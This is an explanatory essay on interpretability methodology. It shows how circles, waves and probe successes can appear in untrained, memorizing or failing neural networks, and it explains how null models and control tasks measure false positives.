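# Interpretable-looking structure in neural networks that fail at the task

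## What structure, failure and use mean

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. Researchers often start with a theory of how a network could solve a task, then look inside the network for a pattern the theory predicts. If they find the pattern, they take it as evidence that the network works that way. Structure here means an orderly pattern in a network's weights or activations that matches such a theory. A standard example is a set of numbers arranged in a circle inside a network that does clock arithmetic.

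Orderly patterns also appear in networks that cannot do the task, including untrained ones. A researcher who finds a pattern such as a circle therefore needs to know how often it appears in these networks, and why, before concluding much from it.

### The inside of a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The calculation runs in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. These intermediate lists are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A network that works on words or symbols starts by looking up a list of numbers for each symbol, called its embedding. If the embedding of "7" has 128 numbers, we can treat it as a point in a space with 128 dimensions and ask what shape the points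 for 0, 1, 2 and so on form together. At the end, the network gives every possible answer a score and outputs the answer with the highest one.

A circuit is the subset of a network's parts that researchers think carries out some behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, a review of the field by Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), adds the condition that the parts must be causally responsible for the behaviour, which is the hard thing to establish.

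### Adding on a clock face

In addition modulo 12, 0 follows 11, so 7 + 8 = 3. The twelve numbers can be placed on a circle, 30 degrees apart, with 7 at 210 degrees and 8 at 240. These angles add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90, and 3 is at 90 degrees.

A network has coordinates to work with, so it needs a way to add angles by multiplying and adding coordinates. School trigonometry supplies one:

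cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The point for 7 is (−0.87, −0.50) and the point for 8 is (−0.50, −0.87). The formulas turn these into (0, 1), the point at 90 degrees. To pick an answer, the last layer can score each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the computed point. The number 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

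A second circle widens that thin margin. Its numbers are 150 degrees apart instead of 30, so the full set goes round the circle five times. When the scores from both circles are added, the correct answer, 3, scores 2 and the best wrong answers score 1. A component that varies as a sine or cosine of the input number is called a Fourier feature, and its frequency is the number of times it goes round.

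Small networks do learn to add by rotation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the design behind current language models) on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the possible sums. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had substantial weight in the embeddings, and the later parts of the network used five of those. In the middle layer, 433 of the 512 units closely followed a single frequency. Cosine scores of the kind just described accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. A network that adds by rotation should therefore have circles in its embeddings and waves in its units and output scores, all at the same few frequencies.

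### Looking for structure and testing its use

Few networks are that easy to read, so researchers mostly use tools to find structure. One such tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some property from the activations. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) uses a circular version, which learns to map the activations for each weekday or month to its place on a circle. When a probe succeeds, a researcher can extract the information from the activations, but later layers of the network may not use it.

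A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that represents the first network's activations with a few active units from a large set. Its training penalizes both reconstruction errors and unit activity, so it learns to use few units at a time. People then look at which inputs activate a unit and give it a label, such as "months". Engels and colleagues found their first circles by grouping SAE units that pointed in similar directions.

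Probes and SAEs only observe a network, while ablation changes it. The researcher removes part of the network or overwrites it, typically with zeros or with its average value over many inputs, and checks whether behaviour changes. Activation patching instead overwrites it with activations from a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying in some activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" moves the answer towards "Paris", those activations carry information about the landmark. The same experiment on the clock would take whatever represents 5 in a run on 5 + 8 and put it in place of whatever represents 7 in a run on 7 + 8, which should change the answer from 3 to 1.

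Structure counts as used when the network's output depends on it and changing the structure changes the output as the theory predicts. If a researcher turns the point for 7 forward by 60 degrees, the clock theory predicts that 7 + 8 will now come out as 5. If the output becomes gibberish instead, the experiment shows that the network needed something in that place, but not that it needed a circle. Nanda and colleagues found that performance depended fairly specifically on the key frequencies. Removing these brought performance down to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a case in a large model. When researchers forced up an SAE unit that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, the language model Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

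### Ways to fail

A network fails at a task if it performs at or near chance on new examples, whatever the reason. In addition modulo 12, which has twelve possible answers, chance is about 8%. The examples must be new because there are only 144 sums, and a network can memorize the ones it trained on.

The simplest failure is an untrained network, whose weights are random because training has not started or because a researcher re-randomized them after training. Another is a memorizing network, which fits its training examples but gets new ones wrong. The same training recipe can produce both networks that memorize and networks that succeed. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a tiny transformer on addition modulo 10 in 42 runs with different random seeds. Five of the runs reached 70% accuracy on unseen sums, Ootani's threshold for generalizing.

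Other networks fail because training stopped too soon. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained fitted their training sums early but did badly on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data, when accuracy on the new sums rose sharply. Researchers call this late generalization grokking. If training had stopped at 5,000 passes, the networks would have failed at the task. Researchers can also cause failure on purpose by corrupting the labels. If they shuffle the answers so that 7 + 8 goes with 11 and 2 + 2 with 6, the network can only memorize them, however long it trains, because no rule connects the sums to their answers.

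Finally, a pretrained language model may have learned a great deal and still fail at a particular task. Engels and colleagues asked models questions like "Four months from January is", which amount to addition modulo 12. Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 right. GPT-2, a much older model, got 10, slightly worse than guessing, even though its internal representations of the months form a neat circle.

### Four combinations and a false-positive rate

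Structure can be present or absent, and the network can solve the task or fail it.

| | Task solved | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Structure present** | The modulo-113 network, with its circles | GPT-2, with a circle of months |
| **Structure absent** | Ootani's successful runs, with no clean circle in the embeddings | Ootani's memorizing runs, also with no clean circle |

The bottom left cell is a reminder that the mechanism a theory describes is rarely the only way to do a task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how changing the training settings can lead networks to learn different mechanisms for the same task.

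Even in the top left cell, where the structure is present and the network solves the task, a theory of how it does so can be false. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, which also has a circle of months and answers most month questions correctly. Asked for six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 by ordinary addition and then converts 14 to February. The paper's probes found no circle for the answer at the layer and position where the addition takes place.

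A method's false-positive rate is the share of networks without the claimed mechanism that still test positive for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone trains 100 networks on addition modulo 12. Of the 50 that succeed, 45 show a circle, and of the 50 that fail, 20 do. If all the successful networks add by rotation and none of the failed ones do, then treating a circle as a sign of rotation has a false-positive rate of 20 out of 50, or 40%.

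A researcher who had studied only the successful networks would know that 45 out of 50 had circles, but not that 40% of the failing networks had them too. The number of failing networks with circles could have been anything from 0 to 50 without changing the first figure. If it had also been 45, finding a circle would give no information about whether a network had succeeded or failed. This is a real gap, since people usually pick a network to explain because it does something well.

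In real cases, the rate needs two corrections. First, some failing networks may contain the mechanism, and these should be excluded from both the numerator and the denominator. If five of the 20 failing networks with circles contained it, the rate would fall to 15 out of 45, or 33%. Second, successful networks that work some other way, as Llama-3.1-8B does with months, should be counted among the networks without the mechanism, which can raise or lower the rate.

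To measure the rate, researchers need to apply the same method to null models, which are comparison networks or datasets that lack the claimed mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known null model in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis at the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

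Tests can accept a large share of candidates known to be empty. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) calls this share the null acceptance rate and computes it alongside the share of genuine candidates accepted. In one experiment, the candidates were proposed mappings between the activations of language models. A common test, which accepts a mapping if either of two similarity scores is high enough, accepted 12 of 20 mappings that were wrong by construction. A second test, which altered activations in one model and checked for the matching effect in the other, accepted none of the 20 but did accept the genuine mapping in all four settings.

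A rate like 12 in 20 applies only to the nulls that produced it. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that anyone reporting such a figure should also state which kind of absence it refers to. A probe that rarely finds circles in random networks might find them very often in memorizing ones.

### Four explanations of structure in a failing network

The pattern may come from the data. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) showed that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, and proved that this regularity shapes the geometry of word embeddings. A circle of months can therefore form without the model doing any addition. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect for numbers. The same periodic peaks appeared in every language model examined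 and in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

Interpretable-looking structure may come from the architecture, or how the network is wired before it learns anything. Random layers scramble their input without erasing it, so regularities in the input can survive into the activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a demonstration with 300 film-review sentences and a language model with random weights. A simple probe on the activations distinguished positive sentences from negative ones better than chance.

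The apparent structure may come from the flexibility of the method. If each of the twelve clock numbers has an embedding of 128 random values, a linear probe has 128 adjustable weights for each coordinate of the circle and only twelve points to place. It can therefore arrange them in a perfect circle, with each number exactly where the theory predicts. Engels and colleagues guarded against this by reducing the activations to their five main directions before fitting a circle.

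In all three cases, the network has no mechanism for the task, or at least the pattern gives no reason to believe it has one. In the remaining explanation, the mechanism is real but its effect does not reach the output. Nanda and colleagues found that their network built its rotation circuit well before its accuracy on new sums rose, while memorized answers still dominated the output. Someone who found circles at that stage and concluded that the network was learning to add by rotation would have been right, even though the network was still failing.

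The same thing can happen on single questions. When Llama-3.1-8B got a month question wrong, Feucht and colleagues patched its internal sum into an ordinary addition problem, and the model gave the correct sum in 63% of those interventions. For "twenty months after October", the model could represent 30 internally and still name the wrong month. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) provides similar evidence, though weaker than patching. Its probes recovered both the true answer to an arithmetic problem and the answer the model gave, but a flexible enough probe could be computing the sum itself from the two inputs.

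## Why orderly structure can appear without the task being learned

Counts of how often months appear near each other in text are enough to produce a circle of months, and the derivation is short. Similar arguments apply to waves in smooth data, patterns in untrained layers, and probes that succeed on almost any labels.

### A circle from word counts

Suppose we make a table of how strongly each pair of months goes together in text. The strength is 1 for a month with itself, 0.6 for neighbouring months, 0.3 for months two apart and 0 for everything further away. December and January count as neighbours, so January's row, running from January to December, is

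1, 0.6, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.6

February's row has the same numbers moved one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. A table in which every row is the one above shifted in this way is called a circulant matrix.

Word-embedding programs such as word2vec give each word a list of coordinates. They adjust these lists so that multiplying two words' lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a number close to the pair's strength in the table. The best way to do this with few coordinates is to use the table's leading eigenvectors. Multiplying a twelve-by-twelve matrix by a list of twelve numbers gives a new list of twelve. For an eigenvector, the new list is the old one multiplied by a single number, called its eigenvalue.

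The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves. To check this for the months, number them from m = 0 for January to m = 11 for December and try the list cos(30m), with angles in degrees. Row m of the table turns it into

cos(30m) + 0.6 [cos(30(m − 1)) + cos(30(m + 1))] + 0.3 [cos(30(m − 2)) + cos(30(m + 2))]

Since cos(A − B) + cos(A + B) = 2 cos A cos B, this simplifies to

cos(30m) × [1 + 1.2 cos 30° + 0.6 cos 60°] = 2.34 cos(30m)

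The sine wave has the same eigenvalue. A wave that goes round k times a year has the eigenvalue 1 + 1.2 cos(30k) + 0.6 cos(60k):

| Times round the year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 2.80 | 2.34 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The largest eigenvalue belongs to the constant list, which gives every month the same coordinate. Researchers usually remove it by subtracting the average from all the points, which is called centring. They then often use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Here the first two components are the cosine and sine with a period of one year. Plotted against each other, they put the months on a circle in calendar order, and together they account for 51% of the variation. The next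 two account for 28% and go round twice a year, so they put January on top of July.

The exact strengths matter little. The waves appear because strength depends only on distance, and the slowest wave comes first because strength falls off gradually.

Real text comes close to these conditions. Karkada and colleagues counted how often words appeared within 16 words of each other in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, and compared this with the rate expected by chance. For the names of months, the association weakened roughly exponentially as the months got further apart in the calendar. The resulting theory predicted the shape of the word embeddings well, and also the shape of the month representations inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The proof covers only word-embedding models, so for language models the evidence is that the predicted shape matches the observed one.

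The distortions also suggest that the structure comes from the text. In the word embeddings, "May" was out of place because "may" is also a verb, and the researchers had to leave it out when computing the components. Gemma could use context to distinguish the month from the verb. The embeddings of years formed an open curve with kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers heavily.

Karkada and colleagues set all the month-to-month entries in their table to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance, but embeddings with 1,000 coordinates still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. Other words also vary with the season, since "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, while the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The wave's eigenvalue grows with the number of seasonal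 words, whereas the deletion affects only 144 entries in a table of 25,000 by 25,000. Deleting the sentences that mention two months is therefore not enough to produce a language model without a month circle.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, got the same circle from a much smaller sample of Wikipedia, 17 million words. The cosine between predicted and actual positions, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels. The shuffled score is well above zero, probably because the comparison first rotates the points into the best fit.

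They also extended the mathematics to other symmetries. In 371 chorales by Bach, how often two chords appear near each other depends mostly on their musical relationship. Embeddings made from these counts reproduce the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory, with a cosine of 0.98. Counting neighbouring chords is enough to produce this diagram, so finding it inside a music model would not by itself show that the model had learned harmony. Other researchers had found stars and planets arranged on a sphere in language models. Counts from four astronomy books gave a weaker match to that arrangement, with a cosine of 0.55.

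### Waves from smooth data

PCA can also produce waves from data that has no cycle in it. Maxwell Shinn demonstrated this in 2023 and called the results phantom oscillations. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) explains that Shinn applied PCA to signals like those in brain recordings. Some varied smoothly over time or space, and others were brief and started at different moments.

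In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) took a list of 250 numbers, made of 50 random values repeated five times each, and made 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount. The components of this dataset are sines and cosines. The original list has no periodic pattern, but across all the shifted copies, the correlation between two positions depends only on the distance between them. The table of correlations is therefore circulant, so the algebra for the months applies again. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derived the same link to waves for physical systems on a grid when their statistics are the same at every point.

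Pure randomness is enough if it accumulates. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long walk of n steps in many dimensions, component k follows

cos(πkt / n)

where t is the step number. Its share of the variation is 6/(π²k²), or 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Because cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. The walker seems to cross steadily from one side to the other and to turn round once, halfway. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and got almost exactly the predicted curves. If the walk has to end where it began, the matrix is exactly circulant, and the first two components draw a closed loop.

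A transformer's activations accumulate like the steps of a random walk, because each layer adds its output to what came from the layer before. A random walk produces one curve that grows with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the purposeful drunkard*, describes plots of activations across layers in which people had interpreted these curves as two behaviours.

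The same applies to snapshots of a network during training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) found a suggestive turning point in a plot of such snapshots, but treated it as meaningful only because it agreed with a separate measurement, the network's error on unusual inputs. That seems like the right standard. A commenter on the LessWrong essay warned against dismissing every such curve, since the turning point can coincide with a real stage of development.

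In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and slower waves explain more of the variation, according to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024). In that study, networks were trained on properties of atomic nuclei, and the leading components of their embeddings separated even proton numbers from odd ones. An even-odd split is the fastest possible wave on whole numbers, so it would come last if the components reflected only smoothness.

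Networks that learn modular addition also don't follow the pattern of slowest waves first. In one network from *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, the first two components had frequency 35, the next two had frequency 8, and the two after that had frequency 25. Plotting two components with the same frequency against each other gave a circle, while pairs with different frequencies gave more complicated looping curves. The task doesn't favor slow waves, because with a prime modulus, renumbering the inputs can turn any nonzero frequency into any other.

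A null model for waves has to use comparison data that is as smooth as the original. Another commenter on the essay proposed scrambling the data many times and checking whether the real components explain more variation than the scrambled ones. A random walk would easily pass this test, because scrambling destroys its smoothness too.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) examined how InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responds as a curve turns through 360 degrees. Waves with two and three cycles per turn carried 18.3% and 12.0% of the variation in its responses. In simulated responses with the same amount of noise but only a one-cycle wave, they carried 0.04% each. This matched null rules out noise as the source of the extra waves, but it doesn't show whether training produced them. Testing that would require running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network.

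### What random layers preserve

An untrained layer with enough units preserves the distances between inputs quite accurately, so patterns in the inputs can survive even though the weights are random. If the weights are independent draws from a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, the squared difference between one unit's outputs for two inputs is, on average, the squared distance between those inputs. A single unit gives a very poor estimate of the squared distance, but averaging over 768 units reduces the typical error to about 5%.

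The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma turns this into a guarantee for a whole set of points. *Compressing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives a version for N points and k random units, with the outputs divided by √k. The probability that every distance stays within a fraction ε of its original value is at least

1 − 2N² exp(−(ε² − ε³)k / 4)

For 12 inputs, 768 units and ε = 0.3, this comes to 99.8%. The formula does not include the original number of dimensions, and the number of inputs matters only through its logarithm. For 12,000 inputs, about 1,650 units give the same guarantee.

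Networks also apply a nonlinear step after each multiplication, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Giryes and Sapiro (2014), in *On the Stability of Deep Networks*, reported a proof that random networks still preserve distances well enough for someone to recover the input from the activations. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) argued that random layers also help with classification, because they pull inputs at small angles to each other, which tend to belong to the same class, closer together than inputs at large angles.

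This second claim was wrong. *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (Gulcu and Güngör, 2019) identifies a mistake in the derivation and shows that distances shrink more when the angle is large. In the corrected result, the squared distance after one ReLU layer is between a quarter and a half of the original, apart from a small error. A random layer therefore keeps the groups already in its input but does not sharpen them.

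They did confirm the 2015 formula for angles. Two inputs at angle θ, in radians, come out of a wide random layer at a new angle θ′, where

cos θ′ = cos θ + (sin θ − θ cos θ) / π

If the inputs to an untrained network form a circle, its activations will too. With twelve inputs spaced evenly around a circle, for example, an untrained layer changes the angle between neighbours from 30 degrees to 28, and the angle between opposite points from 180 degrees to 90. The new angle depends only on the old one, so the matrix of similarities between the twelve outputs is circulant, like that of the inputs, and PCA again shows a circle. In a very wide layer, that circle accounts for 84% of the variation.

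The effect weakens with depth. Opposite points are 71 degrees apart after a second layer and 60 degrees apart after a third, so the activations bunch together and the pattern becomes harder to read, although the activations stay in the same order.

### How much a probe can fit

A linear probe that can map random embeddings onto a circle can also fit meaningless labels. Suppose a researcher has 300 sentences, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and a layer with 768 activations. Unless the sentences' activation vectors happen to be linearly dependent, some linear probe will classify all 300 sentences correctly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

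Thomas Cover counted the possibilities exactly in 1965. His result applies to points in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line. For N such points in D dimensions, the number of two-way labellings that a linear probe with a constant term can get completely right is

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, D)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Four points in a plane have 16 possible labellings, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. If the points are the corners of a square, the two impossible labellings are those that pair up opposite corners. For 300 points in 768 dimensions, the formula gives all 2³⁰⁰ labellings.

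Reducing the number of dimensions makes it harder for a probe to fit arbitrary labels, though perhaps less than one would expect. With the activations for twelve months reduced to five components, as in Engels and colleagues' work, a linear probe can still fit 2,048 of the 4,096 two-way labellings. Fitting a circle is much harder because each coordinate has to satisfy twelve equations with only six adjustable numbers, so there is usually no exact solution.

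The better remedy is to test the probe on examples it did not train on. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, its accuracy on new sentences should be about 50%, however well it fitted the training sentences. Researchers can also train the same probe on control labels, such as the real labels in shuffled order, and see how much better it does on the real ones. Control labels are particularly useful when the same words recur in the training and test data, because a probe can then appear to generalize by memorizing each word's label, even if those labels were assigned at random.

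Karkada and colleagues trained probes to predict a year from its Wikipedia embedding, using 60 of the years between 1900 and 2020, and tested them on another 60. When a probe had as many components as training years, its error on those years vanished and its error on the new ones peaked. Probes with fewer components could predict new years, so the embeddings did contain information about the year. But that information came from which words appear near each other in Wikipedia. Testing on new examples shows that a probe has not merely memorized its labels, but it doesn't show where the pattern came from.

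More flexible tools need even stricter controls, since with a sufficiently flexible mapping any network can be matched to any algorithm.

### Predictions for failing networks

If word counts produce the circle of months, any language model trained on ordinary text should have one, whether or not it can do arithmetic with months. GPT-2, which has the circle but fails the arithmetic, fits this prediction. The once-a-year wave should be the strongest, and oddities in the text should cause irregularities such as the kinks at the world wars. A language model with random weights should have no circle of months in its embeddings, because it hasn't been trained on text.

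Word counts cannot explain circles in networks trained only on modular addition. In a full table of sums modulo 12, the number 7 appears with 8 as often as with 1, and with the answer 3 as often as with any other answer. These counts are equal, so the circular order exists only in the combination of two numbers and their answer, which is the task itself. Storan and colleagues make the same distinction between networks trained on such an operation and networks trained on text that happens to be symmetric. A circle in a modular-addition network is therefore better evidence of a mechanism than a circle of months in a language model. Shuffling the answers removes the circular order, so a circle found after shuffling would most likely come from the method of analysis.

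Smoothness should produce slow waves, open curves and occasional loops whenever a researcher applies PCA to items in a natural sequence, such as layers, training steps or years, whether or not the network succeeds at its task. It gives no reason to expect a few isolated high frequencies like 35, 8 and 25.

Untrained networks should show whatever order their inputs already have. Similar images start out close together, as do sentences that share words, and random layers will keep them fairly close. Arbitrary symbols have no such order, so if the twelve numbers on a clock each get a random embedding of 128 values, every pair will be nearly at right angles, with cosines typically within 0.09 of zero. All twelve points are about equally far apart, so 7 is about as far from 8 as from 1.

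A flexible probe should be able to predict any labels from any network when researchers test it on its own training examples. On new examples, its accuracy should fall to chance unless the inputs or the training text contain the pattern.

None of these arguments is a reason to expect the output to depend on the structure. If a circle exists only because of word counts, smoothness or random layers, rotating the point for 7 forward by 60 degrees should not reliably change the answer to 7 + 8 from 3 to 5.

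## Probes, saliency maps and single units in untrained networks

Layers with random weights keep much of the structure in their inputs, so a pattern found in a trained network may have been there before training. Researchers can check by running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this comparison into a formal test of saliency maps, a popular kind of explanation.

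### Saliency maps that survive random weights

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that matter to a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how much the answer's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant, works backwards through the network in the same way but discards negative values at every ReLU. It usually produces a more attractive picture, often a clean outline of the object.

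Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods in two ways. First, they replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working back to the input. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to over 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, so they had memorized the training labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned about images and their labels should change a lot in both tests.

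Gradient maps changed when the researchers randomized layers, as did maps from GradCAM, which highlights broad regions instead of single pixels. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however many layers they randomized. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still marked most of a handwritten zero as important.

Other methods, such as integrated gradients, gave ambiguous results. Integrated gradients roughly multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because multiplying a random pattern by a picture of a bird leaves the bird's shape visible. When the researchers ranked pixels by absolute value, the original and randomized maps agreed fairly well, but when they kept the sign, the correlation fell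 to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The outlines have a similar explanation. In a network with a single 3 × 3 filter that slides over the image, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions, each pixel affects the filter's output at nine positions. The pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the output is positive. In a region of uniform brightness, the nine outputs are equal, so either all or none are positive, and every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, only some are positive, so the gradient is different. This happens with almost any filter weights, including random ones. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no neural network, produced pictures strikingly similar to the guided backpropagation maps.

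### Objections to the random-weight comparison

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images had biased the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may well highlight it too. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfectly sensitive to the network.

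They built tasks in which the correct map would look different from an untrained network's map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of half the digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one of each pair determining the label. The trained network was about 77% accurate. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both pictures. Guided backpropagation therefore passed the same kind of test it had failed before.

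In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began with two tests that ranked saliency methods differently. In one, they blurred the regions each saliency map ranked highest and measured how much the network's score for its answer fell. Guided backpropagation did clearly better on this test than several gradient methods that had beaten it on the other, the randomization test.

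Gradient maps do well in the randomization test partly because they are noisy. The usual measure of similarity between two maps depends on how much their pixels vary together, so two maps of independent noise score close to zero. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would pass with one of the best possible scores.

Randomizing only the top layers also leaves a lot in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make it affect the output. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights connect both to a unit in the next layer. When the strong group pushes that unit up, the chance that the weak group pushes it up at least as much is only about 3%. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations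 past a layer unchanged, even the output can stay similar. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of such a network, and its scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores.

A partly randomized network may therefore not fail at the task. Randomizing every weight and then confirming that the network performs at chance gives a safer null model. Binder and colleagues' argument about the lower layers also loses its force when every weight is random, and the guided backpropagation maps had stayed similar even in fully random networks. Yona and Greenfeld's objection still applies to such networks.

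Neither group of critics disputes that a map unaffected by the network cannot explain it. Binder and colleagues recommend using the check as a yes-or-no test and not for ranking methods, which seems right. Passing means little, because noise also passes. A map that fails gives no evidence, on those images, of what training did. It may still be correct, because an object's outline can matter to a trained network even if an edge detector would also find it.

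The same reasoning applies to structure inside a network. If a circle also appears in an untrained copy, finding it in the trained network is not evidence that training produced it. The trained network may still use the circle, but only an intervention can show whether it does.

### Probing random encoders

Researchers probing language networks found the same problem at about the same time. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared networks trained on several tasks with one with random weights. All were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. In a harder version, they chose from 1,327 tags that described how the word combines with its neighbours.

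The untrained LSTM was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained network on parts of speech and 8 points behind on the harder tags. But with 1% of the labelled sentences, it did worse than every trained network and worse than a rule that gives each word the tag it most often had in the training sentences.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that their probes, which had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, were memorizing combinations of words and their tags. That would work only if the activations at one word revealed which words were nearby, so they trained probes to identify the nearby words. These probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. The untrained network's random layers had kept the words themselves more accessible, and with enough labelled examples a probe could memorize which tags went with which combinations of words.

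The apparent benefit of training can therefore depend on how much data the probe is trained on. The untrained network looked nearly as good as the trained ones when the probe was trained on all the data, but clearly worse when it was trained on 1%.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, found an even smaller gap on ten tests of whole sentences, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used random layers to combine pretrained word embeddings. The best random design on each test scored on average 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on labelled sentence pairs, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. The comparison with SkipThought is a little unfair, since SkipThought used older word embeddings.

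Some of the success came from using more numbers to represent each sentence. On a task of sorting questions by type, averaging or otherwise pooling the 300-number word embeddings gave an accuracy of 81.5%. Multiplying each embedding by a random matrix to get 4,096 numbers before pooling raised this to 88.8%. This fits Cover's result that a linear classifier can separate more labellings of the same points when the points have more dimensions. Wieting and Kiela concluded that an encoder with 4,096 outputs should be compared with a random baseline of the same size.

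The random encoders used word embeddings that already contained much information learned from text. The results show that trained layers on top of these embeddings added little on these tests, but they do not show that a network with no training at all would do as well.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, changed the labels instead of the network. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "Run" might be labelled an adjective everywhere, whether the sentence used it as a noun or a verb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as

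selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The activations came from ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe was slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it could have learned nearly anything that depends on which word it is given.

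Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which is commonly used to limit memorization by switching off random units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

The same study compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained layer that received ELMo's trained word representations. With a linear probe, the results in percent were:

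| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Training raised the probe's accuracy on ELMo's second layer by only 0.3 points. But the probe was much worse at recognizing individual words from the trained layer than from an untrained one, so it must have relied more on other information to get the real tags right. The two layers differ by almost 11 points in selectivity. The result also supports Zhang and Bowman's finding that untrained layers preserve word identity particularly well.

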